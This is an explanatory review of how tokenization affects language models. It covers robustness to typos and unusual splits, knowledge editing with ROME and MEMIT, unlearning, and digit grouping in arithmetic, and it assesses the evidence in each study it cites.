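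In more than 11,000 trials, some of the failures were what Ayoobi and colleagues call phantom edits, in which the model wrote the same word again in different tokens instead of replacing it. For instance, "HIV" changed from one token to "H" and "IV", and "unbelievable" from one token to "un", "bel" and "ievable". Phantom edits occurred in both large and small models. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat the new tokens as a different word, and therefore as a completed replacement.

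In a closer analysis of Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these mainly to pairs such as " February" and "February", which differ only in the leading space. Another 19.7% of all phantom edits increased the number of tokens, and 2.3% reduced it.

Many of these cases may have a simpler explanation, which is the brackets. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so the tokenizer uses the version without a space. If the same word has brackets in one text and not in the other, an exact copy will have a different token ID. This could also explain some of the longer sequences, because a word that is one token after a space may take several without it. If so, the model copied the word instead of following the instruction, and did not confuse the encodings.

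Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The share of phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% in every model, and most models left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could already do the task and that the duplicate tokens had interfered. But blocking the tokens that spell a word also stops the model from copying it, so the result would be much the same if the model had just been copying. Zheng and colleagues' misspelling test is better evidence that models fail to treat two encodings of a word as equivalent, because they asked the models about the spelling directly.

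### Training the same model with different tokenizers

A model is always unfamiliar with a new split introduced at test time, so comparing tokenizer designs is fairer when each model has been trained with its own tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models to make this comparison. Each has about one billion parameters besides its embeddings, and its training tokens were 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in all of those models.

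The models answered 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, in all five languages. About 60 more covered arithmetic and science. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, producing nearly 5,000 examples in total. The measure of robustness is the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (A_original − A_altered) / A_original

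A model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 72% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20.

| Change | Example | Average drop | Range over the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | "week" becomes "weak" | 0.11 | 0.04–0.18 |
| Typos and other noise, English | "doctor" becomes "doctro" | 0.15 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Typos and other noise, other languages | Turkish "gün sayısı" becomes "güns ayısı" | 0.21 | 0.18–0.25 |
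| Mathematical typesetting code | "6" becomes "$6$" | 0.22 | 0.14–0.29 |
| Word forms, English | "Google is" becomes "Google's" | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | a methane molecule drawn with keyboard symbols | 0.28 | 0.10–0.43 |
| Foreign keyboards and Latin spelling, other languages | Turkish "ş" becomes "s" | 0.31 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Optional pronunciation marks, other languages | short vowels added to Farsi | 0.44 | 0.33–0.55 |
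| Unicode styling | letters inside circles | 0.53 | 0.11–0.61 |

Unicode styling reduced performance the most. Unicode gives circled or decorative letters their own codes, so most tokenizers treat a circled "P" as unrelated to an ordinary one. The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, instead converts many styled characters to plain ones before splitting the text. The model trained with it had a drop of only 0.11, while the other thirteen had drops of 0.51 to 0.61. This is the study's clearest case of a design choice that prevents errors, but the same conversion turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the model cannot distinguish the two or reproduce the difference.

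The average drop across all the changes ranged from 0.17 with TokenMonster to 0.27 with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. TokenMonster has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. It looks ahead before choosing a token and limits the number of ways it can encode the same word, so capitals and spaces change its tokens less. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency explains its smaller drop.

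But TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. That favours it on this measure, because a question the model already gets wrong cannot count as a loss. Multiplying each model's average accuracy by the share it kept gives roughly 63% on the altered questions for TokenMonster and 62% for Tekken. The calculation is crude, since the two averages weight the questions differently, but it suggests that the two models were about equally accurate on the altered questions.

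The relative drop also includes effects other than tokenization. Changing "week" to "weak" made six of the fourteen models fail, although both are whole words with their own tokens. The model with ByT5's tokenizer reads single bytes, so a typo cannot break a familiar token into strange pieces. Its drop on English spelling errors was only 0.04, but its average drop was 0.22, the same as for three of the tokenizers that use longer tokens. Much of the loss must therefore come from the changes to the text, or from how little such text the models' training data contained.

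### Does design matter more than scale?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that this kind of robustness depends mainly on tokenizer design, and less on model size and the amount of training. Their main evidence is three models that use the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drop was 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with one billion and 0.22 with seven billion.

For most pairs of tokenizers, making the model seven times larger improved robustness at least as much as switching from one tokenizer to the other. The larger model reduced the average drop by only 0.04, but just 17 of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 tokenizers differ by more than that, based on rounded averages. Thirteen of those 17 include TokenMonster. The larger model improved most on typos and similar noise, where the drop shrank from 0.15 to 0.09 in English and from 0.24 to 0.14 in the other languages.

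Chance also accounts for part of the spread. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Llama model from three random starting points, and the average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The thirteen tokenizers other than TokenMonster range only from 0.22 to 0.27.

Altıntaş and colleagues also compared four of the models with the versions they had trained on equal amounts of text:

| Tokenizer | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text |
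|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The researchers take the similar averages as a sign that the amount of training matters little. However, Comma's advantage disappeared, and the remaining differences are no larger than those between runs with different random starting points, so these results don't show which of the four tokenizers is the most robust.

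Results from published models also count against the broad claim. Google's Gemma 2 2B uses the same tokenizer as one of the fourteen models and trained on about 20 times as many tokens. Its average drop was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the model in the controlled experiment. Qwen3 8B had a drop of 0.11, also compared with 0.26. That 0.15 difference is larger than the whole range between the fourteen tokenizers, and the tokenizer cannot explain it. Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvements in published models modest and warn that these models differ in many ways at once. Unicode styling still caused an average drop of 0.46 in the published models.

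The results support the narrower claim that certain design choices matter a great deal for some kinds of input. They provide little evidence about rare names. The questions were deliberately easy, and each language had 40, so each question accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the original accuracy.

### Typing errors

A typo changes a word's letters as well as its tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the broken-up tokens cause the resulting errors. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), practical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In 10% of the words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um",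 which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact.

Typos substantially reduced accuracy, while fillers had almost no effect. Qwen3.5 9B solved 84.5% of the original mathematics problems and 84.0% of those with fillers, but only 70.6% when the typos were wrong keys and 56.9% when they were swapped letters.

Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average score over the four tests even when it reasoned at length. The average fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. The drop was larger with reasoning on, but 100 questions per test are too few to be sure that reasoning made the problem worse.

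Prompts with typos also have more tokens. To rule out length as the cause, Zhu and colleagues padded other prompts with neutral words until they were equally long. They tested Llama 3.1 8B this way on 500 mathematics problems.

| Prompt | Average tokens | Fragmentation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
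| Wrong keys | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

This is weak evidence that fragmentation is to blame. Compared with the padded prompts, the model solved ten fewer problems with wrong-key typos but ten more with swapped letters, even though both kinds of typo broke up words equally. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped-letter result doesn't fit the explanation. The control also failed to reproduce most of the effect it was meant to explain. In the main experiment, the same model's accuracy at the same error rate fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with wrong keys and to 42.0% with swapped letters.

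They rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer (an odds ratio of 1.93). The odds ratio was 2.84 with the change in token count held constant, so length is an unlikely cause. But the prompts had typos in anywhere from 5% to 30% of their words, and the regression does not hold the number of typos constant. Prompts with more fragmentation would also have more wrong letters, so the result does not show whether the fragmentation or the wrong letters caused the errors.

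Another test with Llama 3.3 70B shows that fragmentation alone need not do much harm. Zhu and colleagues imitated the mistakes of scanning software, which confuses similarly shaped letters. These errors broke up more words than typos did, yet the model solved 91% of the mathematics problems, compared with 95% of the unaltered problems. Swapped letters broke up fewer words but reduced its score to 79%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to scanning errors producing more familiar fragments.

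Changes to numbers may explain more of this pattern. Swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, which changes the problem, and no model could recover the original. Models that had solved the original problem failed 77% of the time when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it changed only other words. In a separate experiment, swapping letters in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while the same errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5.

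Zhu and colleagues also found that the fragments received a large share of the models' attention. Correcting only the attention to match the original prompt made three of the four models significantly less accurate. Correcting both the attention and the embeddings recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. These results fit the account of how models rebuild words, since attention to a fragment helps only if the fragment contains the right information. They do not show whether the information was wrong because of the letters or because of the split.

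Comparing these results with those of Zheng and colleagues gives a rough way to separate the two. Both teams tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same four benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues split most words differently but kept every letter correct, while Zhu and colleagues put a typo in one word out of ten. The table shows how many percentage points the model's scores dropped with each change.

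| Benchmark | New splits, correct letters | Wrong keys in 10% of words | Swapped letters in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 19.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| PIQA | 12.6 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K | 11.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 |

The prompts differed, and the model's accuracy on the original questions differed by up to 19 points. Even so, on three of the four benchmarks, typos in a tenth of the words lowered accuracy about as much as, or more than, new splits in most of the words. Per word affected, typos seem to do considerably more harm than new splits. Unlike a new split, which leaves every letter in place for the model to put back together, a typo removes information from the text.

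## Editing and removing facts in trained models

Information in a trained model may be wrong, out of date or private. Retraining a large model to change or remove it is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes a few of the model's weights to alter one answer. The best-known methods use the tokens of a name to locate the fact, so whether an edit works depends partly on how the model processes that name.

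### How an edit works

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It represents a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object with a new one, o*, such as "Paris".

ROME changes one feed-forward network in a middle layer. The first of the network's two weight matrices, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector called the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into another vector, the value v = Wk, which the network adds to the hidden state. ROME treats W as a memory in which keys represent subjects and values represent the information the model stores about them.

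The method first reads the key at the subject's last token, where, as described earlier, information about a name tends to gather. The key varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over about 50 short random texts xⱼ placed before the subject:

k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

It then searches for a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the network's normal output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise keeps its meaning.

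Finally, ROME changes W so that the old key produces the new value, while disturbing other stored keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the same formula gives:

Ŵk = Wk + β(v* − Wk*), where β = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

β measures how similar k is to the edited key. The edit has its full effect at β = 1 and none at β = 0. In a good edit, β is near 1 wherever the text refers to the edited subject and near 0 everywhere else.

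ROME makes one edit at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, makes thousands at once, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give its update for one layer as:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the differences between the values those keys should produce and the values they produce now, and C₀ corresponds to C. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that the two methods have the same objective, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error.

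### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers judge edits by three standards. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means it also gives that answer when the question is worded differently. Locality means its other answers stay the same, including those about similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact to measure these, with 21,919 false facts for a model to adopt. An edit counts as reliable if it makes the new answer more probable than the true one. The locality test uses related subjects for which the original answer is correct and checks that it remains the more probable of the two. These are their results for GPT-J:

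| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact made the model give the new answer for most related subjects too. Limiting how much the weights could change meant the edit often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems, but repeated use damaged the model. After 10,000 edits from another benchmark, GPT-J gave the new answer 21% of the time with ROME and 97% with MEMIT.

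### The last token of the name

Both methods work much less well when the edit is in the wrong place. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, moved it from the last token of the subject to the last token of the question:

| Method | Wording | Edit at subject's last token | Edit at question's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Original | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| ROME | Rephrased | 68.4% | 23.6% |
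| MEMIT | Original | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | Rephrased | 64.3% | 27.1% |

Both conditions used the same tokenizer, so these losses reflect the effect of position rather than of how the text was split. They may also be specific to this kind of edit. Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, works at the question's last token but updates a whole layer, including its attention weights, and they report that it outperforms strong earlier methods.

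Edits may work best at the subject's last token partly because each token in most models can attend only to earlier tokens, but this cannot be the full explanation. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited two models in which every token can attend to the whole text. The subject's last token was still the best place for an edit, although its first token also worked well.

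The key at the last token also depends on the text before it. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica. The edit often fails when the question uses "Republic of Slovenia", even though both names end in the fragments "Sloven" and "ia". They measured how far keys in Llama 2 shifted for 100 facts, using a similarity score equivalent to β. Rephrasing the subject generally lowered the score from 1.0 to less than 0.4. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

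Shuffling the name's tokens, as in "ia Sloven", also reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of unrelated keys. This shows that the key depends on token order, but it doesn't test tokenization alone, because shuffling also changes the string.

Different people can have similar keys. Yan and colleagues found that the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, both basketball players, overlap. An edit strong enough to reach every form of one person's name may therefore also affect facts about another person. To address this, they added a small module that learns to bring the keys for different forms of a name together and switches on only for some tokens. It raised success on altered prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points, with little loss of locality.

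### One-token names that break the model

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* that in nearly all such cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of the edited fact was a single token at the start of the prompt.

The cause was an inconsistency in ROME's published code, which Yang and colleagues and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) identified independently. The denominator of Λ should contain the same averaged key twice, but the code combined the average with a key computed from the subject without any preceding text. For most subjects the two keys are similar. But in these models the first token of a text has very unusual hidden states, and a one-token subject with nothing before it is the first token. This shrank the denominator from an average of 9.6 to 0.04 in GPT-2 XL, which made the update enormous.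 Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,085.

The programming error behind this failure had no effect on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral because their tokenizers start every input with a special token, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed as well.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but the edits then rarely worked for these subjects. In GPT-2 XL, only 5% succeeded. Adding random text before the test prompt raised that rate to 100%, though only 17% of the edits carried over to rephrased questions.

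### Several facts about one subject

When a person moves to another country, their employer, address and nationality may all need updating in the model. ROME and MEMIT handle such cases badly because the key represents only the subject, so all the edits share nearly the same key but each requires a different value.

If the edits are made one after another, a later one has β close to 1 for the earlier ones and can overwrite them. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) confirmed this with pairs of edits in GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

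Making the edits together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose u edits share exactly the same key k, and r̄ is the average of the changes they require in its value. MEMIT's formula then gives:

Δk = (ua / (1 + ua)) r̄, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

The value moves towards a compromise between all the requests, which may satisfy none of them.

*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the effect with 100 invented facts. In one version each fact had a different subject, and in the other every fact was about "John Smith".

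| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, same subject | MEMIT-Merge, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |

MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that produces all the new answers for a subject, instead of a separate value for each. Changing a hundred facts about one person at once is an extreme test, but MEMIT's success dropped sharply with only two edits and was below 50% with ten. Fine-tuning did about as well when the edits shared one subject as when they covered many, which supports the explanation that shared keys cause MEMIT's failures.

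This weakness would rarely show up on CounterFact because that dataset averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark that averages 4.9. A different tokenizer would not remove the problem, since two edits to the same name would share a key even if the name were a single token.

Relying on the subject can also make an edit insensitive to the rest of the sentence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) uses an edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. Changing "is" to "is not" in the sentence used for the edit, or in the one used to test it, made little difference. The edit seemed to link "Darrieux" to "English" without storing a statement about her language.

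### Answers longer than one token

The number of tokens in the new answer also matters, and CounterFact again hides much of the effect. Park and Jo found that about 98% of its answers are a single token in Llama 3's tokenizer, so they took facts from another dataset, KAMEL, and used MEMIT to make 200 edits for each answer length.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are ordinary models that generate text from left to right. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a blank for every token of the answer and fill in the blanks over several steps, in any order.

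| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% |

The decline in the ordinary models is modest. If Llama had an independent 2% chance of error at each token, it would complete 92% of four-token answers, close to the observed 89%. The facts also differed between answer lengths, so some of the longer answers may have been harder for other reasons.

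The diffusion models failed more often because the search for v* considered only the state in which the whole answer was blank. Once the model had filled in one token, the edit was no longer optimized for its state. Including partly completed answers in the search raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The tokenizers and answers stayed the same, so most of the loss came from the editing procedure.

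Some tests overstate success on longer answers. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks only the next one. Suppose an edit should change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". The evaluator supplies "Inter", and the model gets credit for adding "Miami", even if it would have begun with "Barcelona" on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself, and that the weaker methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore uses free generation as a core measure. Benchmarks with one-token answers, such as CounterFact, cannot expose this problem because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply.

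Editing becomes much harder when the answer is a paragraph or a piece of code. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, report that even leading methods struggle with more than 100 tokens. They argue that a change to one hidden state has less and less influence as the answer goes on. AnyEdit divides the text into chunks and edits the last token of each so that the model generates the next chunk, which improved accuracy by an average of 21.5% over earlier methods. According to *DynEdit* (2026), the hardest tokens to edit in a long answer are those the model was most uncertain about beforehand, which tend to be names and other content words.

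### Whether edits and deletions last

Developers also use these methods for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget information such as a person's phone number. An edited model that gives the new answer may still contain the old one. Yan and colleagues show mathematically that ROME-style edits leave the old information in place and add a new value to counteract it. This matters more for deletion than for correction, since a private fact is still exposed if the model reveals it even occasionally.

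*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal et al., September 2026) reported that edits and deletions made under the canonical tokenization often do not hold under other tokenizations of the same text.

Developers should check an edit under several tokenizations as well as several wordings before relying on it, and record which wrong answers the model gives. The return of the old answer shows that the edit has failed, but another wrong answer doesn't, because unfamiliar tokenizations lower accuracy even in unedited models.

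Making an edit hold more widely also alters related facts. Baser and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 1,000 pairs of closely related facts, deleting one fact in each pair and measuring how much the other changed. They compared a single MEMIT edit, repeated edits that also covered tokenizations under which the deletion had failed, and fine-tuning of the whole model.

| Method | Other tokenizations that still gave the old answer | Disturbance of related facts, relative to one MEMIT edit |
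|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one edit | 32% | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

The researchers consider fine-tuning less suitable for targeted changes because it disturbs related facts. In their results, however, it left fewer failures and disturbed related facts less than three rounds of MEMIT did. They chose pairs that the model represents in very similar ways, so the damage to an average fact is probably smaller. The formula for β predicts the trade-off, because an edit that covers a wider range of keys for one subject is more likely to include the keys of its neighbours.

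## Numbers and spelling

A model can often make sense of a badly split name because the name appeared in its training text. Most ten-digit numbers never appear there, so when a model adds two of them, it has no stored answer and must calculate with whatever tokens it receives. Spelling can be difficult even for words the model has learned well, because when a word is a single token, the input doesn't show its letters.

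### How tokenizers split numbers

Ordinary BPE creates tokens for digit strings that are frequent in its training text, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer therefore splits four-digit numbers in several different ways. Most later developers added pre-tokenization rules that split all numbers of the same length the same way.

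| Rule | 1234567 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1 234 567 | Trinity Large |

Singh and Strouse identified the older models' rules for splitting numbers into tokens, and Hugging Face covers DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen3 among the models with single-digit tokens and gpt-oss among those with three-digit tokens. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) describes GPT-4o's tokenizer as grouping digits from the left. OpenAI kept that tokenizer through GPT-5.

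Less is known about Claude and Gemini. According to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), both used tokens of up to three digits in mid-2024. But Willison reported that Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, so the three-digit limit may no longer apply to Claude.

Grouping digits from the right is the least common rule. Arcee, which makes Trinity Large, chose it because of Singh and Strouse's results. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company's first implementation took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits and had to be replaced with a three-step procedure.

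### One sum in two groupings

The direction matters because people add from the right. The following sum comes from a test by Zheng and colleagues:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

With groups from the right, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it and at most a carry of 1:

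- 913 + 482 = 1395, so write 395 and carry 1
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, with nothing to carry
- 492 + 877 = 1369, so write 369 and carry 1
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13

When the tokenizer groups digits from the left, the leading tokens add up to 849 + 487 = 1336. The model has to write 133 as the first token and move the 6 to the start of the next. The second pair, with 1 carried from the third, gives 207 + 727 + 1 = 935. Only the 9 and the 3 fit beside the 6, so the 5 moves to the third token. Every later token of the sum mixes digits from the sums of two pairs in this way.

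The groups misalign here because the sum has eleven digits and the numbers being added have ten. If the sum also had ten digits, the groups formed from the left would line up. Splitting numbers into single digits avoids the problem but uses eleven tokens for this sum instead of four. Under all three rules, a model must still anticipate carries because it writes the leftmost digits first.

Meister turns alignment into a score. For a number of d digits, the ideal cuts come after digits d − 3, d − 6 and so on, as in a number written with commas. If P is the share of a tokenizer's cuts that are ideal and R is the share of ideal cuts that it makes, the score is:

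F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A ten-digit number has ideal cuts after digits 1, 4 and 7. Grouping from the right scores 1, while grouping from the left cuts after digits 3, 6 and 9 and scores 0. Splitting the number into single digits makes all nine possible cuts, so precision (P) is 3/9, recall (R) is 1 and the score is 0.5. That score is misleading for predicting arithmetic errors, because a single-digit token cannot span two place-value columns. For a nine-digit number, the left and right groupings are identical.

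### What went wrong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse tested whether misaligned groups cause errors in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, not tokens, so they wrote the numbers with commas to force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Each model added 90 pairs of seven- to nine-digit numbers after seeing eight solved examples in the same format. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

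Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the gain probably doesn't depend on commas being the usual way to write long numbers. Commas also add tokens, which gives the model more computation before it answers. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse put separators between groups counted from the left, and in another test added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

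They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 sums, in which they controlled the length of the answer:

| Grouping | Length of the answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | Any | 25 of 1,300 (2%) |
| From the left | Same as one of the numbers added | 56 of 900 (6%) |
| From the left | Longer than both | 367 of 400 (92%) |

Nearly all the loss of accuracy occurred in sums where the digit groups of the answer could not line up with those of the numbers being added. In 365 of the 367 failures in the last row, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the second token, like the 6 in the example above. Accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum needed, so these were not just harder sums. In either grouping, most of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, as a wrong carry from the next group would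 produce.

When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite a sum with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the sum already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. GPT-3.5 could evidently work out the right grouping, but did so only when it rewrote the numbers.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was much smaller in GPT-4 by June 2023 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models override the effect more easily and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI had not disclosed their sizes.

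### Regrouping without changing the text

Zheng and colleagues tested grouping more directly by running Llama 3.1 8B themselves and choosing its tokens. They gave it 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. It answered 36.5% correctly with the digits grouped from the left, as is usual for Llama, and 70.2% with the digits grouped from the right.

Only the grouping differed, so it accounts for the whole gain of 33.7 percentage points. Unfamiliar splits usually lowered the model's scores, but this one nearly doubled accuracy because it suited the task. The model still got 30% of the problems wrong with well-aligned groups, so misalignment was not the only cause of its errors.

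Both studies changed the digit grouping in models that had already learned a different one. According to Singh and Strouse, the ideal experiment would train the same model on the same data with different grouping rules. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments of this kind from 2024, in which single-digit tokens consistently led to better arithmetic. Longer tokens also have an advantage, because the text takes fewer tokens and carries cross fewer token boundaries.

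Tokens can also be too long. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers in models that learned to add six-digit numbers. One split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most of them a single token. The embeddings came to encode whether a number was even and its last digit when the tokens were three digits long, but the paper found no such structure with whole-number tokens. A likely reason is that each whole-number token appears less often in training, because there are 900,000 six-digit numbers but only 1,000 three-digit strings.

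Comparisons across many tokenizers are harder to interpret. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with dozens of tokenizers and found that a higher digit score correlated with better prediction of program code (ρ = −0.62 with bits per byte, where fewer bits are better). It also correlated with worse results on a test of English grammar, where digits should hardly matter. Meister traced the grammar correlation to five Unigram tokenizers, which learned no multi-digit tokens and whose models did well on grammar.

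### Giving the model a number's value

Even with good groups, a model has to learn from examples that 153 is slightly less than 154, because the token IDs don't show it. Dutulescu and colleagues tried supplying this information. They placed a special marker before each number and computed the marker's embedding from the number's value x:

e = f(x)

Here f is a small network trained with the rest of the model. The ordinary digit tokens follow the marker, so the model still receives the exact digits.

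When the model writes a number of its own, it doesn't yet know x. It has to estimate the marker's embedding from its current hidden state h, using another learned function g. Training therefore combines three losses:

L = L_true + L_estimated + λ(1 − cos(g(h), f(x)))

L_true measures how well the model predicts the text when it receives the true embedding f(x), and L_estimated measures the same when it receives its own estimate g(h). The last term moves the estimate closer to the true embedding, with λ set to 0.5.

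They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on nearly 22 million exercises involving whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. All the models used single-digit tokens. The table compares the standard model with the version of the marker that gave the most exact answers:

| Task | Standard model | With value marker |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 68.7% | 72.4% |
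| Addition | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Division, answer as a fraction | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| Division, answer as a whole number | 73.9% | 70.9% |
| Remainder after division | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The marker helped most with multiplication and fractions, and slightly hurt two other kinds of division. It doubles the computation needed for training, because the model has to process each example twice, and it adds a token to every number. Dutulescu and colleagues call the work a prototype and did not test the marker in a large pretrained model, where many strings of digits are telephone numbers or software versions whose numerical value means little. The standard model got a third of the additions wrong even though single digits can't be misaligned.

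An earlier method, xVal, represents each number with one token and a continuous value. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, notes that xVal handles size smoothly but loses the exact digits, so it is unsuitable for exact arithmetic.

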